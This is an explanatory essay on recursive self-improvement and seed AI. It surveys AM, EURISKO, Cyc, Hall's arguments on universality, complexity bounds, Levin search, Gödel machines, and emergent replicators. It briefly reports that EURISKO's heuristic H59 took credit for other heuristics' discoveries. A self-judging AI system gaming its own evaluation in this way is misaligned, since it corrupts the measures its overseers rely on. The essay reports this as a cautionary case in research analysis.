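Lenat had assumed that heuristics would be one more subject for the program to explore, like sets or numbers. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, report that exploring heuristics turned out to be much harder than he had expected, and that the difficulty also revealed why AM had done so well. They pointed to how the programs represented what they knew.

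AM was making small changes to short Lisp programs, though it seemed to be exploring mathematics. This worked because many useful mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp, so a small change to one often produces another. Lenat came to think AM's success was something of a fluke, and he credited it to the people behind Lisp.

English words show the same effect. Changing one letter of "cat" can produce "bat", "cot", "cap" and many other words, but changing one letter of "refrigerator" produces a spelling mistake. Similarly, as AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, fewer of the changes to them produced anything meaningful.

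The problem was worse from the start for heuristics. Each had an "if" part and a "then" part, and either could run to more than a page of Lisp. Small changes almost always made a heuristic useless or harmful. For example, a heuristic called H12 applied only when several conditions all held. EURISKO tried to generalize it by replacing "and" with "or", so that any one condition was enough. The new rule applied much more often, but it wasn't useful any more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote new rules against making such changes.

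Lenat solved this by breaking the heuristics into smaller pieces. He noticed, for example, that many rules ended by printing something, so he created a slot for final printing and moved that code into it. After many such revisions, the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to three, and small changes began to produce good heuristics again. EURISKO could also create slots, and on average it added one for every seven heuristics it found.

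According to this diagnosis, blind changes can produce improvements if most of the nearby possibilities make sense. Whether they do depends on the language the program uses for its ideas, and people had designed nearly all of that language for AM and EURISKO. It is harder to see how an unintelligent core could find a better language once its old one stops yielding improvements. EURISKO made a start by adding new slots, but Lenat had done most of the redesign himself, over about six years.

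### Did AM do what Lenat said it did?

Some researchers doubted whether anyone could learn much from AM, because Lenat's account of it was unclear. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, accepted that the program's performance was impressive but found its techniques obscure. They used it as an example of a wider problem in AI, in which people built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. The paper, which Partridge (1990) later reprinted, warns in its introduction that a researcher's written theory may not match the program in detail. If it doesn't, the program's success is no evidence for the theory.

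Lenat presented AM as proof that a few hundred general heuristics could guide mathematical research. If some of the important work took place in code he hadn't described, readers couldn't tell how much of AM's success came from the heuristics. Lenat agreed with his critics' general point about standards in the field and accepted that he had been careless in places. He said AM really had about 150 rules, some of them very large, which he had divided into 243 when he wrote them up. He also said much of AM's power came from writing and testing tiny Lisp programs, which fits his later diagnosis. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM's behaviour a success but the research method a failure, because nobody had run the follow-up studies that would explain why AM worked and why it stopped.

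Ken Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, took up some of that work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO, and concluded that a discovery program can continue only if it can use its discoveries to make further ones. Suppose a program has 115 concepts and one way of combining any two. It can make about 13,000 combinations and then stops. If it can also combine the results, it can make well over a hundred million combinations in the next round. Haase called this reuse the cycle of discovery, and said that progress halts wherever the cycle breaks.

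He found a break at AM's most celebrated result, its discovery of numbers. A heuristic called CANONIZE compared two relations AM already had, "is the same list as" and "is the same length as". It looked for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same length would become identical. The solution was to replace every item with the letter T, so that every list of three things became T, T, T. Lenat named the resulting objects "Numbers", and AM then defined arithmetic on them.

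Haase objected that AM had only produced rows of Ts, and that it was Lenat who took T, T, T to stand for everything that comes in threes. Haase admitted that this objection could seem merely philosophical, but he also had a practical one. CANONIZE could recognize only a handful of relations, all based on simple changes to lists. A row of identical Ts had no structure left for it to work on, so CANONIZE could never use its own results, and AM used it only once.

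Lenat had written that it would be unfair to give AM a heuristic that could guide it in only one situation, but AM's leap from sets to numbers depended on a rule that helped once and could not have helped again. So AM bootstrapped itself less than it seemed to. Haase's analysis also weakens the case that open-ended self-improvement is a fallacy in general, because a broken cycle is a fault in one design, and a better program might not have it. He was writing such a program, called Cyrano, in which the counterpart of T, T, T was the class of all lists with three members. In 1987 Cyrano was not far enough along to show whether the repair worked.

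### Cyc and the knowledge threshold

Lenat concluded instead that his programs had known too little. He had been leaning towards this view since AM. In 1979 he wrote that a researcher could spend a couple of hours entering a new concept by hand, or let AM waste far more time discovering and mastering it. He thought entering it by hand was almost always better.

In 1984 Lenat began to act on this with Cyc, the common-sense project that Hanson and Yudkowsky later disagreed about. He and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that imitate human experts, set out the theory behind it in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). They argued that a program can perform a complex task well only if it knows a great deal about the world in which it works, and they called this the Knowledge Principle.

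According to the Breadth Hypothesis, an intelligent program in an unexpected situation must be able to fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant subject. Suppose a medical program reads that a patient weighs 700 kilograms. If it knows only about infections, it may calculate an enormous dose of antibiotic. A nurse would guess that someone had left out a decimal point, because she knows roughly how much people weigh and what typing mistakes they make.

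Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that a program's intelligence would change in kind when it crossed certain thresholds of knowledge. For Cyc, the most important change would be in how it learned. A program that knows almost nothing can't make sense of an encyclopedia, so people have to tell it everything. Once it can understand most of what it reads, it can learn the rest for itself, as a French learner who knows two thousand words can. They therefore believed that a core could bootstrap itself if it started with enough knowledge.

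Unusually, Lenat's team predicted when it would become cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly on its own and from online texts than to keep entering knowledge by hand. Cyc had about half a million entries by the late 1980s. The team expected about 5 million by the middle of 1990 and about 50 million by the end of 1994, which is roughly when they predicted the crossover would come.

The crossover did not happen. Cyc found some commercial uses and grew over decades to tens of millions of entries, but it still depended mainly on people to enter and organize its knowledge when Lenat died in 2023.

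This failure shows how hard it is to predict where a knowledge threshold lies, even for people who have worked on the problem for years. It does not refute the idea of a threshold, which may be higher than Lenat's team thought or may require knowledge in some other form. Language models have since weakened one part of the argument by showing that a machine can start without a large store of hand-entered facts and learn a great deal by reading before it understands much. They still need an enormous amount of human knowledge, which fits the Knowledge Principle quite well.

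### Hall's case against universality

Hall asked whether these failures revealed a law about all learning machines or only the limits of particular ones. He called the level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit "universality". The name comes from the theory of computation, in which a very simple machine can compute anything that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Hall wanted to know whether learning has a similar threshold.

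An AI could have human-level intelligence without being universal. If people built an AI as intelligent as themselves, it could build another at the same level, and so on forever, without any of them being able to build a better one. Greater speed would not make an AI universal either. Hall estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program would run a thousand times faster on hardware of the same cost and could read a book in a second. Even at that speed, if there were ideas the program could never grasp, it would only reach its limits sooner.

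His first argument against universality comes from animals. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but each species has a clear limit, and chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. People also learn fastest in childhood, in fixed phases such as the one for language, and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. No individual's intelligence grows without limit. Since no known mind is universal, he argues, anyone who believes in universality should explain how it would work.

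The chimpanzee example shows that a mind can learn a great deal and still be unable to bootstrap itself, which counts against starting from a weak but general core. But a more capable mind might be past the threshold for bootstrapping, so the example doesn't show that every mind has a ceiling. The argument about human adults is stronger, but it concerns individuals with fixed brains and short lives.

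The argument from experience gave the bootstrap fallacy its name. The founders of AI listed self-improvement among their topics in 1955, and in 1958 McCarthy proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which was meant to learn generally but never did. According to Hall, later systems either learned from experience within an area their designers had fixed in advance, or were general but "learned" only when someone programmed them. AM and EURISKO came closest to combining generality with learning from experience, but both eventually stopped making progress. Genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by mutation and selection, reached a similar limit.

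Half a century of failure is good evidence that self-improvement is hard to start, and anyone who promised in 2007 to start it from a small program would have needed a very good explanation of what was different. The failures are much weaker evidence that self-improvement is impossible, because they had particular causes, such as Lenat's unwieldy heuristics and Haase's broken cycle, and all of them occurred on computers far less powerful than later ones.

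The most theoretical of the three arguments concerns inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to prefer one conclusion over another when the evidence fits both. Lenat's *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* gives the example of the sequence 1, 8, 1, 27, 1, 64, 1, 125, 1. Most people who solve it say the next number is 216, because every second number is a cube. Logically, any number could come next, but they choose 216 because they expect simple patterns. Without some such expectation, nobody could learn anything from the numbers.

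A learner with a strong bias learns fast because it considers few possibilities, but it fails when the truth is not among them. Weakening the bias lets it consider more possibilities, but it then needs far more evidence and time. According to this argument, any learner fast enough to be useful must therefore be limited in what it can learn.

Hall replied that a learner can change its bias. A single scientist may be stuck with the wrong assumptions all her life, but a scientific community contains people with many different assumptions, and over time it can find some that suit the problem. This is a good reply to the claim that every learner is stuck with its initial bias, but it doesn't remove the trade-off, because the community's way of choosing between biases has a bias of its own. Even so, the argument against open-ended self-improvement is weaker than it seems, because a learner can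 keep improving in this world without having to cope with every logically possible one.

### Hall's case for universality

On the other side, Hall cited Ray Solomonoff's mathematical ideal of prediction, which finds any pattern in any data but which no computer can run. He gave more weight to examples from nature and history.

Hall began with evolution, which had the same problem as AM. It searched for useful structures, and each one it found enlarged the space of further possibilities. By analogy with AM, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, he inferred that living things have some technique for keeping the search manageable as they become more complex, and that programmers might be able to copy it.

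This is a fair answer to the claim that an unintelligent process must always stall. But it doesn't show that a neat technique exists, because evolution may have succeeded largely by searching so much. EURISKO's simulated animals give Hall some support. They hardly improved under random mutation, but when EURISKO learned which changes belonged together, a single generation could produce an animal with thicker fur, more fat and smaller ears. Perhaps real genes also make useful combinations more likely, but Lenat called that a radical hypothesis.

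Hall argued from human uniqueness by comparing people with their nearest relatives. By his figures, there were about 100,000 chimpanzees, and about that many humans were born every eight hours. Neanderthals had brains 10% larger than ours, yet their technology stayed much the same for 100,000 years, and they disappeared within about 6,000 years of modern humans arriving in Europe. Hall thought such a large difference in results required a difference in kind, and that "a general, unlimited learning ability fits the bill".

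The comparison makes it plausible that our ancestors crossed some important threshold, but it provides little evidence about whether their new ability was unlimited. A species that could learn ten times as much as its rivals and pass it on to its children might also take over the planet, even if its ability to learn was limited. Hall himself noted that nobody knew whether Neanderthals had language, which could account for much of the difference.

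Hall found the scientific community the most convincing example. Individual scientists forget things, grow old and become attached to their theories, but the community goes on. It has replaced its basic assumptions many times and has learned things that no human ancestor needed to know, such as why the ground is moving through space. Hall saw no upper limit on what it could learn. He argued that if people can build machines as intelligent as a person, they can build enough of them to form a scientific community, and that this community would be universal.

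A few centuries of progress show that science hasn't yet reached a limit, but not that there is no limit. Science has also been mostly weak self-improvement, in Yudkowsky's sense. This may not matter much for Hall's purpose, since a community of AIs could work on its own software as well. A more practical difficulty is that a thousand copies of one program may all share the same blind spots. Hall worried that a single mind, even an immortal one, could become stuck in its ways, and thought that progress often needs a maverick who defies the rest of the field. His community would therefore need members who think differently from one another.

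### Where Hall put the threshold

Hall concluded that universality is possible and that the scientific community has it, but he did not conclude that a small program could bootstrap itself. He thought that people who called open-ended self-improvement a fallacy were right about the minds and programs they knew, which were all below the universal level, and were wrong only to extend the rule to everything above it.

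He suspected that the average person is also just below that level. He wrote that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140 and that about 1% of people become scientists or engineers. He therefore wondered whether a very fast AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. In his view, self-improvement can continue without limit only once there is a community of human-level AIs that have reached the level of research scientists, so he expected any takeoff to be slower.

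The figures are the weakest part of Hall's argument. He admitted that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate, and the proportion of people who become scientists depends at least as much on how many scientists a society will pay as on ability. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", since automatic programming was then among the least developed parts of AI. But programming became one of the first skilled jobs that language models could do well. As Yudkowsky had suggested, an AI might therefore be good at working on its own code while still well below a research scientist in other ways, so the threshold could be lower than Hall thought.

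## Can a small program produce a mind far more capable than itself?

AM and EURISKO stalled because of faults in their own designs, which a better program might not have. A mathematical objection to small cores would apply to every design. The objection is that a program can't create anything more complex than itself, so a small program can't turn itself into a powerful mind. The premise is very nearly a theorem, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

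### The complexity objection

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, because one line of code can print them. For a record of a million coin tosses, the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the record itself, or about a million bits. The exact length depends on the programming language, but switching from one general-purpose language to another changes it by at most a fixed amount, because an interpreter for either can be written in the other.

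Suppose a program P has no input and no source of true randomness. Someone stops it after n steps and copies everything in its memory. However large the copy is, she can describe it completely by giving P, the number n, and the instruction to run P for n steps and print the result. Written in binary, n takes up about log₂ n digits, so

K(memory after n steps) ≤ |P| + log₂ n + small terms,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and |P| is the length of P in bits. The small terms cover the instruction itself and a few bits to mark where n ends. Logarithms grow very slowly, so a trillion steps add only 40 bits and a trillion trillion add only 80.

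Rewriting doesn't get around the bound, because if P writes a better program, which writes a better one still, the whole series is one long run of P. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked for a model of recursive self-improvement in which the agents receive no outside information about how to improve. He later proposed one, and according to Yampolskiy, he proved that the complexity of the nth version of such a program grows no faster than log n, which seems to leave room for very little new knowledge.

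*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a Twitter user who used the bound to argue against any intelligence explosion. He defined intelligence as the ability to predict the world, and argued that a better predictor must be more complex because it captures more of the world's complexity. Since no program can produce one more complex than itself, he concluded that no program can produce one more intelligent than itself.

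### Why the bound doesn't limit ability

The argument fails because it assumes that a better predictor must be more complex. For example, a program that predicts the path of a ball thrown on the Moon with the equation of a parabola is shorter and more accurate than one that stores a hundred measurements and draws straight lines between them. According to the post, a bad predictor can be extremely complex, because it takes a lot of information to specify all its particular mistakes.

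Some readers thought the Twitter user was making a narrower claim about the shortest possible program at each level of ability. If a program is already the shortest that predicts as well as it does, any program that predicts better must be longer. That is true, but a seed AI written by people is very unlikely to be the shortest program of its ability, and it could improve a great deal without reaching that limit.

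In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky pointed out that random noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity, so a program could add random bits to itself and become more complex without becoming better at anything. He also imagined a short program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, makes them compete, and prints the winner. The winner might have very intricate biology, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no higher than the program's, because running the program produces the winner.

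A game-playing program shows what does grow. Suppose one megabyte of code, or 8 million bits, contains the rules of a board game and a procedure for learning from self-play. It runs for 10²¹ steps, which would take eleven and a half days on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ steps a second. By then it has trained a neural network whose weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, fill 10 gigabytes, or 80 billion bits. The complexity of those weights is still at most about 8,000,070 bits plus a small constant, so the file is about ten thousand times longer than its shortest description. (Any random choices have to come from a fixed procedure for generating random-looking numbers, which is part of the megabyte.)

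Someone with the weights can get a strong move in a fraction of a second, while someone with only the original megabyte has to wait eleven and a half days first. The weights store the results of that computation. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count the computation, because it measures the length of the shortest program regardless of how long the program runs. A comment under *Contra Anton* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go from their rules by playing against itself. Its Kolmogorov complexity is almost the same after 10²⁰ games as after one, since only the number of games differs, but it plays better after 10²⁰.

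Yampolskiy's survey includes an attempted proof that contains the same mistake about time. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The program did the rewriting itself, so, according to the proof, it could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. This only shows that "can't solve" can mean either "can't solve now" or "can never solve". A program that can't solve a problem today may be able to solve it after a month of improving itself, just as a student who can't yet read French may be able to learn.

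### Measuring computation already done

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of this stored work in 1988. An object's depth is roughly the time that a program close to the shortest possible takes to produce it. The alternating digits are shallow because a short loop prints them quickly. The coin tosses are also shallow, because a program that contains them can copy them out. The trained weights may be deep, if no program of about a megabyte can produce them much faster than the original did. Bennett showed that a fast and simple process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, except by very unlikely luck. A small core can therefore produce something deep, but only by running for a long time.

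Depth measures how long an object took to make, but it doesn't measure how much there is to learn from it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of that for an observer with limited computing power. The observer looks for the cheapest description of some data X, made up of a model and a list of corrections for what the model fails to predict. Among all models P that run within a time limit T, it chooses the one that minimizes

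|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The length of the model is |P|, and the other term is the average number of bits the corrections take. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the best model. A record of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because no model helps to predict it.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that are either on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to name one. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the starting one. Rule 15 produced simple patterns, which the models learned almost at once. Rule 30 produced rows that looked random to the models, and they made no progress. With rule 54, the models kept improving slowly as they learned more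 structure. All three rules are equally short, so the computation produced the difference in how much there was to learn.

In another experiment with rule 54, the researchers let a model work through the intermediate rows instead of predicting the answer directly. With enough computing power, this model suddenly did better than the others, and the epiplexity fell sharply. It had probably found the short rule and was applying it. The larger models had been learning shortcuts for a calculation they couldn't carry out in full. Much of what a game-playing network has learned may also consist of such shortcuts, since a player with unlimited computing power could search every possible continuation.

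The experiments are stronger evidence than the proofs that computation can create structure. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of its size, which they call a very modest amount. They think it likely, but have not proved, that a program's length sets no fixed limit on how much learnable structure it can generate. Epiplexity also counts useful and useless structure equally. So a short program can generate a great deal worth learning, but someone who wants a mind from it still has to show that it will generate the structure a mind needs.

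### What a closed program can't learn

The complexity objection is partly right. If someone tosses a coin in another room, a program can't work out how it landed, and neither can any successor it builds. Lenat found the same difficulty with discovery programs, which could never learn facts that their simulators left out. A small core with no input can master a game whose rules it contains, but it can't deduce the geography of France.

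In mathematics, Yudkowsky argued, observing the world is not much help with theorems, because a closed program with unlimited memory could write out every experience it might have and its own reaction to each. Such a program still could not solve some problems, such as deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop. But he argued that this limit could lie beyond the abilities of an entire simulated civilization, and that a program of a few hundred bits might produce such a civilization. The example needs unimaginable computing power, so it shows only that a short program could in principle produce a far more capable mind.

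The bound also rises once a program has input, because the complexity of the data adds to that of the program. A trained language model, for example, can be far more complex than the code that trained it. The objection therefore doesn't apply to a small core that takes input. Mahoney accepted a similar restriction in a later message, saying that neither machine learning nor human education counts as recursive self-improvement, because both use information that wasn't there at the start.

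The strongest recent case against closed self-improvement concerns language models that learn from their own output. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a model Q that writes text and a successor R that learns to predict it. The successor's average error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the unpredictability of Q's text and D(Q‖R) measures how far R differs from Q. Training R can't change H(Q), and D(Q‖R) is smallest when R is identical to Q. The perfect student is therefore an exact copy of its teacher, and nothing in the procedure pushes it to become better.

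Repeated imperfect copying reduces diversity. In a simplified model, each generation draws N samples from the previous one and copies their frequencies exactly. Rare items drop out by chance, and the mixture loses on average 1/N of its remaining diversity each time. With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the original diversity is left after 100 generations.

A little outside information may be enough to prevent this. Zenil and colleagues work out what happens if each generation mixes in a shrinking share of real data. If the shares are a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the original error falls towards zero. If they are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half of the error remains forever. The error falls towards zero only if the sum of the shares grows without limit.

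The correction doesn't have to come from human writing either. Zenil and colleagues accept that a program can improve by playing against itself, because the rules of the game determine the winner regardless of the program's own judgment. A proof checker can provide a similar independent test in mathematics, as can a stopwatch when the goal is faster code. Zenil and colleagues' objection is therefore weak against a small core with a good independent test, but stronger against a program that has to become better at everything. Such a program may have to improve its own tests as it goes, and a system that judges itself can become more consistent without getting any better. EURISKO had this problem on a small scale when its heuristic H59 took credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

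### Von Neumann's threshold

The worry that machines can build only simpler machines is older than Kolmogorov complexity. John von Neumann noticed that a factory usually seems more complicated than its products. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that below a critical size "the process of synthesis is degenerative", but above it each machine can build others more complex and more capable than itself.

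Von Neumann solved this by giving the machine a written description. One part of the machine can build anything from a description, and another part can copy a description without interpreting it. Given a description of the whole machine, it builds a duplicate and then gives the duplicate a copy of the description. If someone adds plans for an extra part to the description, the offspring will have that part and pass it on.

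This design proves that a machine can reproduce without loss and that its descendants can inherit additions, but it doesn't show where useful additions come from. Von Neumann didn't calculate the critical size, so the threshold was a conjecture about what would happen once reproduction worked. His idea doesn't conflict with the Kolmogorov bound, because he was considering how many parts a machine has and what it can do, rather than the length of its shortest description.

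### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Some very short definitions do describe something close to perfect intelligence, at least for prediction. Ray Solomonoff's method considers every program that could have produced the data so far, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that output x.

Suppose the data are 0101010101. One program, 20 bits long, repeats "01" forever. Another, 35 bits long, prints those ten digits and then only ones. The shorter program gets 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) times as much weight, so the method assigns a high probability to the next digit being 0.

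If a program of k bits generates the data, the method's total error is at most k bits, however long the data continue. The error on each digit is the logarithm of one over the probability the method gave to the right answer. The bound holds because the method gave the correct program a weight of 2^(−k) from the beginning. The method can therefore learn any computable pattern without being told what kind to expect.

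However, no computer can run it. Calculating the weights exactly requires knowing which of infinitely many programs will eventually produce the data, and no program can work that out in general. A practical version has to leave out most of the programs.

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a simple program could come close to universal prediction. He showed that every predictor fails completely on at least one sequence. A program can generate that sequence by running the predictor and always writing the opposite of the digit it predicts. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a predictor that can eventually learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of roughly n or more, even with unlimited time and data.

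This is a much better argument against small cores than the one on Twitter, because here more ability does require more complexity. A closed program can't rewrite itself into a predictor that handles every sequence up to a complexity far above its own. But the theorem concerns every sequence, including ones designed to defeat that predictor. Legg also showed that a simple program can learn some arbitrarily complex sequences. For example, a program that looks for repetition can learn a sequence that repeats the same billion random digits forever. A seed AI would have to cope with the world rather than with every possible sequence, and nobody has shown that the world is as hard to predict as the sequences Legg designed to defeat a predictor.

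Some researchers have suggested that language models already approximate Solomonoff's method, which mixes the predictions of many predictors. A mixture that gives one predictor a weight of 0.1 can never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it, because log₂ 10 is 3.32. Zenil and colleagues compared 26 versions of language models with a standard method that counts how often each digit has appeared. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the counting method and the median was 36.5 bits behind. Over 256 digits, the three closest models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture might if it gave the counting method a smaller weight. Models can therefore predict text very well without Solomonoff's guarantee.

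### Levin search and its price

Levin search, which tries every program, is a core that computers can run. Leonid Levin described it in 1973 for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all programs side by side and gives each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. Whenever a program produces an answer, the search checks it.

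If a program of L bits would solve the problem in t steps, Levin search finds the answer within roughly 2^L × t steps, plus the time for checking. Because the factor 2^L doesn't grow with the size of the problem, Levin search is as fast as the best possible method, up to a constant factor. The difficulty is that this constant doubles with every bit added to the program's length. The table gives the approximate search time for a program that, once found, solves the problem in a millionth of a second.

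| Length of the program | Cost relative to running it directly | Search time on one computer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10⁶ | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 10¹² | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 10¹⁸ | 37,000 years |
| 80 bits | 10²⁴ | 38 billion years |
| 100 bits | 10³⁰ | 40 million billion years |

A hundred-bit program is about as long as a dozen typed characters, but a billion computers working together would still need about 40 million years to find it.

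Yampolskiy noted that nobody knows how small a seed AI could be, and that brute force might find one if it were very small. In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, Mahoney guessed that the minimum might be the complexity of the hardware or programming language plus that of some model of the environment. He said the complexity of that model was unknown. Even a tiny model of the environment would put such a program far beyond the end of the table.

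The search also needs a reliable test. Checking whether two numbers multiply to give a third is easy, but there is no such check for intelligence. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given nontrivial property of behaviour. Researchers can still test a particular program on a thousand problems, but it might fail on the next one. Levin search also makes no use of programs that are almost right, whereas evolution and most machine learning build on partial success.

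### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design for strong self-improvement, a computer that can, in principle, rewrite every part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements. It starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms, or starting assumptions, describe its hardware, its own code, the available knowledge of its environment, and its goal. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making it now would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine makes the change.

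Suppose the machine finds a way to fetch its memories twice as fast. Before adopting the new routine, it must prove that switching now has a higher expected value than leaving the code alone and continuing to search, because the search might soon find something better. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that the machine never makes a change it would have done better to postpone.

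The guarantee is relative to the axioms and the goal. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful change is beneficial. The guarantee also covers only the changes the machine makes, and it may never make any. If the machine never finds a suitable proof, it will keep its original program, however unintelligent that program is.

Finding the proofs is likely to take an enormous amount of computation. Searching all possible proofs in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof needed. Schmidhuber instead uses a version of Levin search to look for short programs that write proofs, so the machine can quickly find a long proof that has a simple pattern. A proof without such a pattern still takes as much computation to find as the table suggests, and a proof that one complicated program will serve a goal better than another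 in the real world is unlikely to have one.

Some improvements can't be proved to help. Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine, showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine has to ignore an improvement if the statement that it helps is one of these. Schmidhuber thought this was no great loss, because people can't do much without a proof either. But engineers routinely adopt changes because they worked in tests, and very few of those changes have been proved to help. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a more recent system, also rewrites its own code but uses tests instead of proofs.

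A related result, Löb's theorem, makes it hard for the machine to verify its successors' reasoning. A consistent formal system of this kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. The machine therefore can't justify handing over to a successor with the same axioms by proving that whatever the successor proves will be correct. It can still prove narrower claims, for instance that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one in less time.

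### Other limits on self-improvement

Yampolskiy collected many other possible obstacles. Some are limits so high that they hardly matter to a program starting from a small core. Physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter can do, but he thought current machines were very far from that limit. On some problems, more intelligence also eventually stops helping. For example, once a program plays checkers perfectly, it can't get any better at it.

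It can also be hard to tell whether a change is an improvement. If one version of a program is better at chess and another is better at poker, someone has to decide how much each game matters. Small errors that do no harm at first may build up over many generations until they damage the program or its ability to judge its successors. These are serious difficulties for a program that has to judge its own work, but software developers face them too and still improve their programs.

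Yampolskiy also suggested that a program can't model itself completely, because the model would fill all its memory and leave no room to record the results. But a program usually doesn't need a complete model. In the board-game example, the code is one ten-thousandth the size of the trained weights, so the program could easily store a second copy of the code, change it and test it on another machine.

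Yampolskiy named the obstacle most relevant to small cores after Baron Munchausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The least complex program that can improve itself might be too complex for that program to understand. In his example, a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. A more intelligent animal also has a more complicated brain to understand, so he thought a program might even lose the ability to analyse itself as it improved. No theorem settles this, because it depends on how quickly a program's understanding grows compared with its complexity.

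## Has general ability ever grown from almost nothing?

No theorem rules out a small program growing into a capable one, but that doesn't mean any program has done so. Since 2017, researchers have run several experiments that began with random code, empty programs or random numbers, and each produced something useful that nobody had designed. However, the researchers always supplied more than the phrase "from scratch" suggests, and the resulting abilities were about as broad as the researchers' tests.

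### Self-copying programs from random code

The experiment with the least designed content was not meant to produce intelligence. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes and treated each as a program. The programming language had ten instructions, which move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte, and repeat a loop. Any other byte did nothing. The computer joined two randomly chosen strings, ran them as one program, separated them, and repeated the process with another pair. Instructions and data shared the same space, so each run could overwrite both strings.

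The researchers set no goal and gave no scores. Even so, in 40% of runs a program that copied itself over its partners took over the memory within about 16,000 rounds, or roughly a billion short executions. In a variant with a different language, good replicators usually appeared after about a minute, or 180 billion instructions. Earlier work had often started with a replicator already in place. As *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes, Thomas Ray's well-known Tierra system began with one that Ray had written himself.

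Agüera y Arcas and colleagues thought replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote one another. Two of them have since revised that view. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that detects a replicator without waiting for it to spread. The pairing process produced its first replicator after about 5 million programs on average, while random strings took 29 million. But random strings in which half of the bytes were set to be instructions took only 450,000, about a tenth as many as the pairing process. Interaction between programs was essential only for spreading a replicator once it existed.

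Odds of one in 29 million are about the same as those of tossing 25 heads in a row. At a million programs a second, Levin search would cover that many possibilities in about half a minute, so blind luck is a sufficient explanation.

Chance did not produce replicators in every language. None arose from random strings in SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, or in a modified version of it, even after billions of executions, though replicators planted by hand spread quickly in both. The shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write takes 60 bytes in SUBLEQ and 25 in the modified version. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, only one random string in about 10⁶⁰ would work, although variants that also worked would improve the odds. Lenat explained AM's success similarly, saying that blind changes find ideas that are short in the language people have chosen.

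Some replicators did improve. In a simulation of the Z80, a real microprocessor, the first ones copied themselves a couple of bytes at a time, and later ones displaced them by using an instruction that copies whole blocks. But copying was the only thing that helped a program survive, and the only thing the programs got better at. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the interpreter, which gives the instructions their meaning, also stayed fixed. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues left open how much complexity such a system could reach.

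### Learning algorithms from empty programs

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) gave blind search the goal of inventing machine learning. They divided a learning algorithm into three parts: one prepares the memory, one makes a prediction, and one makes changes after receiving the right answer. All three parts started empty, and the search could fill them using 65 operations from school mathematics, such as multiplication, sines and averages. They left out calculus, which people normally use to work out how to train a neural network.

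The search kept a population of programs. It repeatedly picked a few at random, copied the best one, made a random change to the copy and discarded the oldest program. The programs had to tell apart two kinds of object in tiny photographs, such as cats and trucks. Ten thousand processes ran for five days, which is about 137 years of work for one processor core. At the speeds Real and colleagues report, they would have searched through at least eight trillion programs.

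The best program classified 84.06% of new pictures correctly. A simple neural network designed by people scored 82.22%, and an even simpler method scored 77.65%. The winning program used several techniques that researchers had already invented, such as adding noise to the pictures during training. Its margin over the neural network is small, but the search started without any built-in knowledge of neural networks.

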